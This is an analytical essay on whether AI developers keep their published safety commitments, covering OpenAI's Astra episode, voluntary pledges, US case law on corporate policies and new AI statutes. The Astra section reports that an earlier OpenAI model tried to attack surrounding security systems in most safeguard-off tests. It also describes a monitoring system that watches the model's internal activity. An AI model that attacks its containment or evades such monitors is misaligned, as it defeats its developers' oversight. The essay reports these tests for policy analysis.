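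The revision made other parts of the framework stricter. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said it brought "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published at the time, praised the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but complained that OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right, because a company can tighten its list of safeguards and still leave itself free to decide when they are good enough.

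OpenAI brought back something like the persuasion category in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. The new framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among the risks OpenAI assesses, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The new framework does not include the escape clause about rivals or any duty to halt development. Both remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

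### Silent lapse and waiver

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned, and moved the work elsewhere in the company. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

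This looks like a broken promise, but the wording makes that hard to establish. OpenAI set no share for each year and no way of reporting how much it had used, and the four years do not end until July 2027. It also promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, and it has so much more now that a small part would probably satisfy the letter of the pledge. Anyone who understood the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's effort would have good reason to feel misled.

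The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit have lapsed more visibly. Eight of the twenty signatories are still missing from METR's list of published frameworks, although the deadline for the original sixteen was February 2025. METR's count records only whether a framework exists, not whether the other twelve signatories follow theirs. But publishing a framework is quite easy, and a signatory that publishes nothing by its deadline, without explanation, has failed to do it.

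A waiver would leave fewer public traces than any other departure. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company promises to document the group's decisions, and employees may ask for a summary, subject to limits on very sensitive information. It also promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise them, so employees could know about a waiver that the public does not.

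No frontier developer appears to have announced that it was waiving its safety policy for a particular model. This is weak evidence that waivers don't happen. Companies may seldom need them. If a company judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and what its policy then requires, it can often get the result it wants by interpreting the policy.

### Reinterpretation

Google first made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. It published the card about three weeks later. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to report on significant new models when it released them publicly. It explained that the first version was experimental, which would mean the duty had not yet arisen, although members of the public were already using the model. If a company can postpone a safety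 report by calling a release experimental, the commitment does little for the people who use the model first.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 matters more, because it tested the strongest promise in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must "halt further development" of models with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards for them. Such a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not specified any of these safeguards or standards when it published the rule in 2025.

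| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused some work on it |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was on hold and that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
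| Later in September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only those internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The rest of Astra's development continued under closer monitoring.

One defence is that OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. But OpenAI's Governance Framework cites, as an example of the company's caution, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It would be odd to exercise this caution everywhere except at the threshold with the most serious consequences.

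OpenAI could also argue that the stricter requirements were the missing standards, so the halt ended as soon as it had specified them. The wording allows this reading, but it makes the promise much weaker than it sounds. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra the night before it announced the new requirements. On this reading, a company could discover that it had a dangerous model, issue standards the next day and continue development. OpenAI would still have to meet the framework's separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI itself judges whether they do.

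A complete halt might also have been worse for safety, because it would have stopped the safety and alignment work that OpenAI said it was moving to the more secure systems first. This is a good argument that OpenAI should have written a different rule, but a weaker one that it followed the rule it had.

Chief executive Sam Altman described OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" more loosely. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if model capabilities outstripped work on safety and alignment. OpenAI did take action, but almost any response would fit that description.

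OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it still described the update as a future task, and it did not mention a new version when it designated Astra two weeks later. OpenAI had only avowed an expectation, so it broke no promise by being wrong. But an update would have been the natural place to set out the missing standards, and outsiders could then have compared OpenAI's actions with them.

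### What Astra cost OpenAI

Although OpenAI read the duty to halt narrowly, it kept the framework's promise to have safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, even though doing so set back its work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

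By 18 August, a significant number of research tasks were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, such as those for running code. The monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated systems that investigate more thoroughly. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

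Not all of the delay was due to the framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra was not involved. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the pause to strengthen its training systems. The company held back some larger training runs for longer while it set higher standards for them. OpenAI might have done much of this without a written policy.

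OpenAI also presented evidence that the new safeguards had helped. In one test, it gave models very difficult hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI had other layers of protection in place.

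In its system card for Astra, OpenAI (2026) stated that the model was its first to reach the Critical threshold. This classification is the most telling part of the episode. OpenAI decides which threshold a model has reached by holistic judgment, so it could have called Astra an unusually strong High model and avoided the question of a halt. A company that cared only about launching quickly would probably have done that.

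OpenAI may also have had other motives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, and another serious incident would have been expensive. These motives don't make the restraint insincere, since a company can have several reasons to keep its word.

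### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

Individual cases cannot show how often companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

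The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned credit on two of the three questions.

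Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a low score does not prove a breach. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly do not develop their own models.

The commitment on public reporting is different because the companies had specifically promised to publish. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven questions on it, because Wang and colleagues found no adequate report of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. That comes closer to a breach, though OpenAI could dispute how much detail the commitment required.

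High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

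The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because they don't measure what the companies would have done otherwise. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

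Disclosure is also only one part of accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses an account with three requirements: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The White House created no mechanism for even the first. If a company scored zero on protecting its weights, nobody was responsible for asking it to explain.

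### What departures reveal about the original intention

A company that abandons a commitment may have meant it at the time. Google left its weapons pledge in place for almost seven years and gave up the drone project that had caused the protests. This is much easier to explain if Google intended to stay out of weapons and later changed its mind than if it lied in 2018.

xAI had less time to change its mind. When a company misses its own three-month deadline for a document, either it did not plan the work properly or finishing the document on time was not very important to it. Neither amounts to lying. But both count against the idea that xAI had firmly resolved to meet the date, which is what a promise is supposed to express.

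OpenAI's duty to halt is harder to interpret. The company said in the same document that it expected to revise the framework before a model reached Critical, so it may never have had a settled intention to halt. It may have written "halt" as a placeholder, intending to decide what to do when the time came. It could still have taken the danger seriously, as its conduct in August suggests it did. But readers who took the rule literally would have believed that the company had decided more than it had.

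A list of departures does not show that AI developers usually break their word, because journalists report missed deadlines but few people notice when a company runs a promised test on time. The cases suggest that some commitments are easier to keep than others. OpenAI accepted several weeks of delay and a large bill for monitoring, burdens it could estimate and end. Google's weapons pledge would have kept it out of a whole line of business indefinitely. A company may sincerely intend to keep a commitment as long as the burden stays below some limit, without saying what the limit is or even having worked it out.

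The best evidence of what OpenAI intended when it pledged computing power would be its budget for the second half of 2023. If nobody had planned how to give the researchers their share, that would be much stronger evidence of insincerity than the team's collapse the following year.

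## How courts have treated published company policies

Waivers can be hard for outsiders to detect, but Enron thoroughly documented its waivers of its code of conduct. The code prohibited employees from profiting personally from firms that did business with Enron. In 1999 and 2000, the board approved three waivers to let its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up private investment funds whose main business was trading with Enron. U.S. Senate investigators found that the funds made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

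Enron's board approved the first waiver in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. A month earlier, a specialist at the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had warned a colleague of "conflicts galore".

Enron had technically followed its code, which allowed such an arrangement if the chief executive found that it would not harm the company's interests. Kenneth Lay approved it. Two directors told the Senate that the board had therefore "applied" the code and not waived it. The board's papers had explicitly asked for a waiver, but the directors' argument had some merit because the power to make exceptions was part of the code. The second fund is harder to defend because its sales document named two of Fastow's subordinates as principals, and neither had a waiver.

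After Enron collapsed, Congress required public companies to disclose when they waive their ethics codes for senior financial officers, but it did not prohibit the waivers.

A company's published policy does not by itself give outsiders a right to enforce it. In the United States, anyone who wants to hold a company to such a policy mostly has to use the law of contract, reliance, securities fraud or consumer deception.

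### Contract

American courts have enforced some staff policies as contracts, even though a policy that a company writes and posts by itself doesn't look like a bargain. Contract law enforces bargains, in which each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets. On the usual theory, the employer promises a benefit and the employees accept by continuing to work.

When the insurer Blue Cross hired Charles Toussaint in 1967, it gave him a manual that said it dismissed staff "for just cause only". It later dismissed him, and a jury found that it had broken this rule. The Michigan Supreme Court reinstated the verdict in *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980). It held that an employer's policy can give employees enforceable rights even if nobody negotiated over it and the employee learned of it only after being hired. The court considered it enough that the employer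 chose to publish the policy and gained a more loyal workforce by doing so. A company can therefore acquire such an obligation even if no one there intended to make a contract.

The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1995. Two engineers at the utility PG&E had persuaded a jury that the company broke a policy against demoting staff without good cause. An appeal court threw out the award because it held that courts should not enforce such agreements, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

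Blue Cross and PG&E had acted against policies that were still in force. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court considered a company that changed its policy before acting against it. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain them and find them other posts. It said it would keep this policy as long as there was "no change that will materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". In January 1990 it warned them that the policy might not last. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April and offered better pensions and severance terms in its place. Sixty former managers sued. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the change described in the policy had happened.

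Pacific Bell won anyway, by four votes to three. The majority held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits (those employees have already earned, such as accrued pensions). The managers objected that a promise the company could cancel was not a real promise. The majority answered that Pacific Bell had been bound by the policy until the company ended it, and that the policy had protected the managers until then.

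The judges disagreed most sharply about the condition. The majority held that a condition fixes how long a promise lasts only if it names an event that people can ascertain, such as the end of a war. It considered a material change to a business plan too vague, so the policy had no fixed duration. Chief Justice Ronald George thought the condition was clear enough. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it meant "a serious financial situation" and was not an "easy out", and had conceded in court that no such situation had arisen. He objected that the majority's rule would let a company attract staff in good times by promising job security, then cancel the promise in a downturn, when staff would need it most.

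George's reading of this policy seems better, since Pacific Bell never claimed that its condition was impossible to measure. But most American courts that had considered the question agreed with the majority's general rule. The federal appeals court that had asked for California's view then confirmed in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* that the company had been entitled to end the policy.

In a minority of states, employees have more protection. In 1999, the Arizona Supreme Court ruled on a case involving ITT, a company that had promised to lay off its newest employees first. In its handbook, ITT expressly reserved the right to amend this rule. Four years after employees signed for the handbook, ITT changed the rule, and ten days after the change took effect, it laid off some employees the old rule had protected. The court held that if the rule had become part of the employment contract, ITT could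 not change it without the employees' agreement, and that they did not agree merely by continuing to come to work.

The Michigan Supreme Court held in *In re Certified Question* (1989) that an employer may revoke a policy of dismissing employees only for cause, even if it never reserved the right to do so. Kenneth Bankey had sold advertising time for Storer Broadcasting for thirteen years under such a policy. Storer withdrew the policy in January 1981 and dismissed him in March. The court reasoned that people ordinarily understand a "policy" as a flexible guide to decisions, and that nobody can legitimately expect one to be permanent.

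The court set two limits on this power. The employer must give reasonable notice to everyone affected, because the court thought a policy announced prominently should not be withdrawn quietly. The employer also must not act in bad faith, for example by suspending the policy just long enough to dismiss one person. One judge, Charles Levin, added that employees who had long worked under the old policy might deserve some remedy even after a proper change.

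In these states, an amendment clause does not always decide whether a company can change its policy. A company in Michigan can amend its policy without one, while Arizona courts may block a change even if the company has one. In Michigan and California, much depends on whether the company warned people in time.

All these claimants worked for the company they sued. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2009), the federal Ninth Circuit instead heard claims from workers at factories that supplied Wal-Mart in China, Bangladesh and other countries. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code of conduct on pay, hours and child labour. In the code, Wal-Mart stated that it "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to implement and monitor these standards. The workers alleged that only 8% of the audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that Wal-Mart pressed inspectors to approve factories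 that broke the rules.

The court assumed that all this was true and still dismissed the case. The sentence about inspections appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract specified consequences for a supplier that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The court concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to monitor its suppliers but had not promised them that it would, so the suppliers' workers had no promise to enforce.

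Someone who read only the words "will undertake" could reasonably have taken them as a promise. The Wal-Mart decision shows how much a court can infer from a heading and the absence of any penalty. It is also a bad precedent for the people a safety policy is meant to protect, because the factory workers were the obvious beneficiaries of the company's code and had no claim under it.

### Reliance

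A person who has acted on a promise can sometimes enforce it without having made a bargain. American lawyers call this promissory estoppel. In the standard formulation, it has four elements:

- The company made a promise.
- It should reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act, or to refrain from acting.
- The person did so because of the promise.
- Only enforcement can avoid injustice.

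Many courts also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous. They can limit the award to what the person lost by relying on it.

In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), a Missouri court enforced a company board's resolution to pay Anna Feinberg, a long-serving employee, $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. The directors asked for nothing in return, so there was no contract. She retired about a year and a half later and received the full amount for several years, until new management decided the payments were only a gift and halved them. The court made the company pay in full despite the change of management, because she had given up her job in reliance on the promise.

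Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, lost a similar claim in 1980. U.S. Steel's managers had told them repeatedly that their mills would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers had made concessions to keep them profitable. When the company announced that it would close the mills, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the condition had not been met. The mills were profitable by the workers' calculation, but the court accepted the company's method, which also counted overheads. The workers had relied on what they were told, but they lost largely because nobody had settled in advance how to measure profit.

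The promise to Feinberg named her and a sum, and it let her choose the date. People who rely on a company's general announcements seldom have anything so definite, but a personal assurance can help make up for that. In a Michigan case that Hornberger describes in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, an administrator had told an Ingham County employee that she "was not to be terminated other than for a proper cause". The state's supreme court held that a jury could treat this as a clear and unequivocal assurance of job security. A recruiter's statement about a policy can therefore matter more than the policy's wording, if the recruiter had authority to make it.

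### Securities fraud

Securities law prohibits a company from misleading investors about its policies, but does not require the company to follow them. Under the main federal rule against fraud, investors must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and that the speaker knew it was misleading or was severely reckless. They must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

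Many claims based on company codes fail because courts regard the statements in them as puffery, too vague or aspirational for reasonable people to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna, which had received more than 75 notices from regulators about breaches of the rules for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Over the same period, Cigna had published a code of ethics affirming its "responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called the code "a textbook example" of puffery. It contrasted Cigna's statements with those of the solar manufacturer JinkoSolar, which had told investors about its pollution equipment and about environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day.

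The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its standards of business conduct, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after breaking them. The court held that such a code is inherently aspirational. If merely publishing a code guaranteed compliance with it, every violation by an executive could become securities fraud.

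BP's statements about safety were more specific. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP accepted the advice of an independent panel and announced a new safety management system. Over the next few years it told investors that the system would cover "all operations" and provide "a single operating framework". In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Investors then alleged that BP had designed the system to cover only rigs it owned. BP rented the Deepwater Horizon from a contractor, and early that year six of the seven wells it was working on in the Gulf used contractors' rigs.

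The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2013) recounts Judge Keith Ellison's rulings on these claims the year before. He took "all", "each" and "single" at their dictionary meaning and found that two of the statements misled investors by leaving out the exception for rented rigs. He also allowed investors to sue over twelve other statements, about BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, its ability to contain a spill, and the rate at which oil was escaping. But he rejected claims based on vaguer language, such as "Safety remains our number one priority and we can see clear progress", according to Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations*.

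Judges have drawn a similar line in cases about other disasters. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010, a court let investors pursue claims that the company had published misleading injury rates. Claims also went ahead against the Brazilian mining company Vale, which had told investors that all its dams were certified as stable before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. In a case about an earlier BP oil spill in Alaska, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about the chief executive's boast of "world class" leak detection. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*, the court allowed all the other claims, including one about management's stated belief that BP was complying with environmental law.

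A company does not get this protection merely by calling a document a code. In *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*, the law firm A&O Shearman describes a New York judge who refused to read the Cigna decision as a rule that codes of conduct are always puffery. The defendant, the jewellery company Signet, had stated in its code that it made employment decisions solely on merit. Investors alleged that women there had to tolerate sexual harassment to get promoted. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that Signet later settled for $240 million.

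A specific and misleading statement is fraud only if it was made with the required state of mind. Judge Ellison at first dismissed the claims about BP's two misleading statements because the investors had not adequately alleged that state of mind. Federal courts in Texas look at what the officials who made or approved a statement knew, and do not combine the knowledge of all the company's employees. If engineers know that their colleagues ignore a safety policy, but the executives who describe the policy to investors do not know this, the company may not have committed fraud.

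Investors can also sue more easily over a claim about the present than over a plan. A federal statute protects many forward-looking statements if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. When the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014) returned to the BP case, it noted that BP's statements in 2007 and 2008 began as "expressions of intent, design, and early implementation". By 2009 BP was reporting that its Gulf of Mexico operations had completed the move to the new system, a claim investors could compare with the facts. The judge still did not let investors who had bought before the explosion sue as a class, because they had no acceptable way of calculating their losses together.

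In Pettit's terms, securities law treats a statement of intention roughly as an avowal, so a later change of mind is not fraud.

### Consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to show that any particular customer read a company's statement and relied on it.

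This gives it an advantage over private claimants. After the September 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA for airline security research, although the privacy policy on its website said it would not share such information. Passengers sued, and in 2004 a federal court in Minnesota rejected their contract claim. The court regarded the privacy policy as a general statement of company practice, and the passengers had not claimed to have read it.

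That same year, the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had told customers that it would not sell or rent their personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting this information to marketers, including details about customers' children. It then revised its privacy policy to permit the rentals and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one.

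The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their data while the old policy was still in effect. It also alleged that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the revised policy to data it already held, and had failed to give the notice it had promised. The settlement barred Gateway from sharing the older data unless customers actively agreed, and required it to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

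Gateway could still change its policy for new customers. But customers who had given their details under the old terms had already done their part and could not take the information back. Their position resembles that of employees with vested benefits, and the FTC gave them similar protection. Gateway settled, so no court tested this reasoning.

A settlement with the FTC can turn a company's policy into a binding order, as happened with Facebook. In 2009 Facebook changed its website so that some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The FTC accused it of deceiving users, and the settlement became a final order in 2012. The order required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, and to undergo outside privacy assessments for twenty years. Facebook could not change this order by itself, as it could its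 privacy policy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the penalty depended on the order and not on Facebook's original privacy policy.

### A promise to delay a release

Suppose an AI developer publishes this clause: "We will not release a model that crosses our biological threshold until an outside laboratory has confirmed that its safeguards work." The policy also says the board may amend it at any time. Two years later, a model crosses the threshold. The company might keep the clause and secretly skip the laboratory check, or the board might delete the clause and release the model the next day. The table shows the likely result in each case in the United States, leaving aside AI-specific statutes.

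| Who complains | If the company secretly skips the check | If the board deletes the clause the day before release |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who joined because of the clause | A possible contract or reliance claim | A possible claim, mainly about the lack of notice |
| An investor | A possible fraud claim, if the company implied that the check had taken place | Probably no claim, if the company disclosed the change |
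| The FTC | A good case, if the clause mattered to customers | A weak case, unless customers had already given something up |
| Someone whom an attacker harms with the model | Probably no claim based on the policy | Probably no claim based on the policy |

The engineer would first have to show that the clause was a promise to staff. The managers at Pacific Bell sued over their own jobs, while this clause concerns what the company sells. It would help if a recruiter had said that the company would never release an unchecked model. If the engineer could show a promise, a court would probably find that two years was a reasonable time to keep the policy, but one day would hardly be reasonable notice of the change. Deleting a rule to release one model also looks rather like Michigan's example of suspending a rule to dismiss one employee. But the engineer has kept both job and salary, so there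 may be little loss to compensate. Even a successful claim would probably lead to a payment after the release rather than delay it.

The FTC could try to extend its argument against Gateway to an AI developer, saying that the developer built this model under the old policy and could apply the new one only to later models. The analogy works for customers who signed long contracts or supplied sensitive data because of the clause, but not for the general public, who gave the developer nothing in exchange.

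Small changes to the wording could alter these results. "We are committed to releasing models responsibly" would probably be puffery. "An outside laboratory checks every model before release" is a claim about present practice, and investors could sue over it if executives knew it was false. A promise of 90 days' notice would give a court a definite period to apply, so it would not have to decide how much notice was reasonable.

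Under *Asmus*, whether a developer can end a conditional clause early may depend on how definite the condition is. If the developer promised to keep the clause "as long as our competitors behave responsibly", a court could find the condition too vague to fix how long the promise lasts, and let the company end it on reasonable notice even if every competitor had behaved well. If it promised to keep the clause until a federal licensing law for AI came into force, anyone could tell whether that had happened, so an engineer with a contractual right to the clause could argue that the company had to keep it until then.

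## Laws and lawsuits that hold AI developers to their published policies

An engineer who sues over a broken safety policy first has to show that it was a promise to staff. Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties from a large AI developer that breaks its own policy, without having to show a promise to anyone. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union goes further. California has also sued OpenAI under much older laws, partly over what the company told the public about its safeguards.

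### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The statute defines the framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

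A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

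Because the law requires developers to "comply with" their published policies, a developer can now face a penalty for skipping a test that its policy requires, even if nobody relied on the policy and the model turned out to be harmless. Previously, the developer would have faced a claim only if it had also broken a contract, misled somebody or violated some other law.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow the framework.

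SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still violate the law.

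A true but selective statement would be harder to judge. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, did not disclose how close the company's private estimate of its research speedup was to the threshold. A court would have to decide whether the omission misled readers about the company's management of catastrophic risk and, if so, whether the company had acted reasonably.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators amended the bill to reduce the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even $10 million would have been small compared with what a leading developer might lose by delaying a model for a month. The penalty is therefore unlikely to deter a company that has decided a breach is worthwhile, although the lawsuit and the publicity might.

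The attorney general also has to find out about the breach. If leaders secretly waive a safety rule, the only people who know may be the employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against these employees for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

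### A standard the company writes for itself

Suppose again that a developer's policy forbids releasing a dangerous model until an outside laboratory confirms that the safeguards work. If the clause is part of its framework and the company secretly skips the check, it violates SB 53. If the board deletes the clause and the company releases the model the next day, the company complies with the law as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so the public might not learn about the change until four weeks after the release.

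This is more lenient than Anthropic's own amendment clause, which allows no delay in publication. SB 53 does not prohibit changes that weaken a framework or require the justification for them to be good. But the framework must cover ten subjects, including the procedure for updating it. If a developer writes a 90-day notice period into that procedure, the duty to comply should apply to the notice period too. A company can therefore use the statute to make its own amendment clause enforceable, though it doesn't have to choose a strict one.

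The company also decides how strict its framework is. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it defines its thresholds, but does not set a level at which the company must stop work. If the framework leaves the decision to stop to the company's overall judgment, the attorney general has to show that the company did not really exercise that judgment. If the framework contains an escape clause, a company that properly invokes it is complying with the law.

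Enforcing whatever a company has written gives its lawyers a reason to write less. Requiring developers to cover certain subjects limits this only a little, because they can describe their approach to each one vaguely. The duty to explain changes may do more. Zhu found that companies have often left out material changes when they described revisions to their policies. A large developer that did this with the framework the law requires would now risk a penalty. It could still abandon a safeguard, but it would have to disclose the change and give a reason.

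### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature's original bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policy, but the amendments removed that rule.

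The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. These are large-scale risks to such things as public health and safety. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

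Companies that sign the safety chapter write their own frameworks, choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and commit to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks meet those criteria. When they change a framework, they must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days. If a company weakens its framework to permit a release, it has complied with that framework, but the European Commission can still find that it failed to mitigate the risk as the Act requires.

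| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, following the Code if it has signed |
| What the developer must do about a change | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons | Give it to the AI Office with reasons within five business days |
| Safety duty apart from the framework | None in SB 53 | None in the amended act | To assess and mitigate systemic risk |
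| Who enforces the law | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $600 million, so the European penalty could plausibly affect a release decision.

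### Separate documents for the law and the public

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI's Governance and Preparedness Frameworks are a similar pair, so each company now has one document for regulators and another with its better-known commitments.

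If only the first document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic could break its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the duty to comply. The statute's wording gives this reading some support because it refers to the framework in the singular. It requires a company to have "a" framework covering the listed subjects, and penalises the company for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework".

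But the definition covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to qualify. The statute does not explicitly let a company choose which of its protocols count. An attorney general could argue that a developer with two such documents must follow both, or that together they are its framework. That argument is reasonable, but the company's reading is at least as natural.

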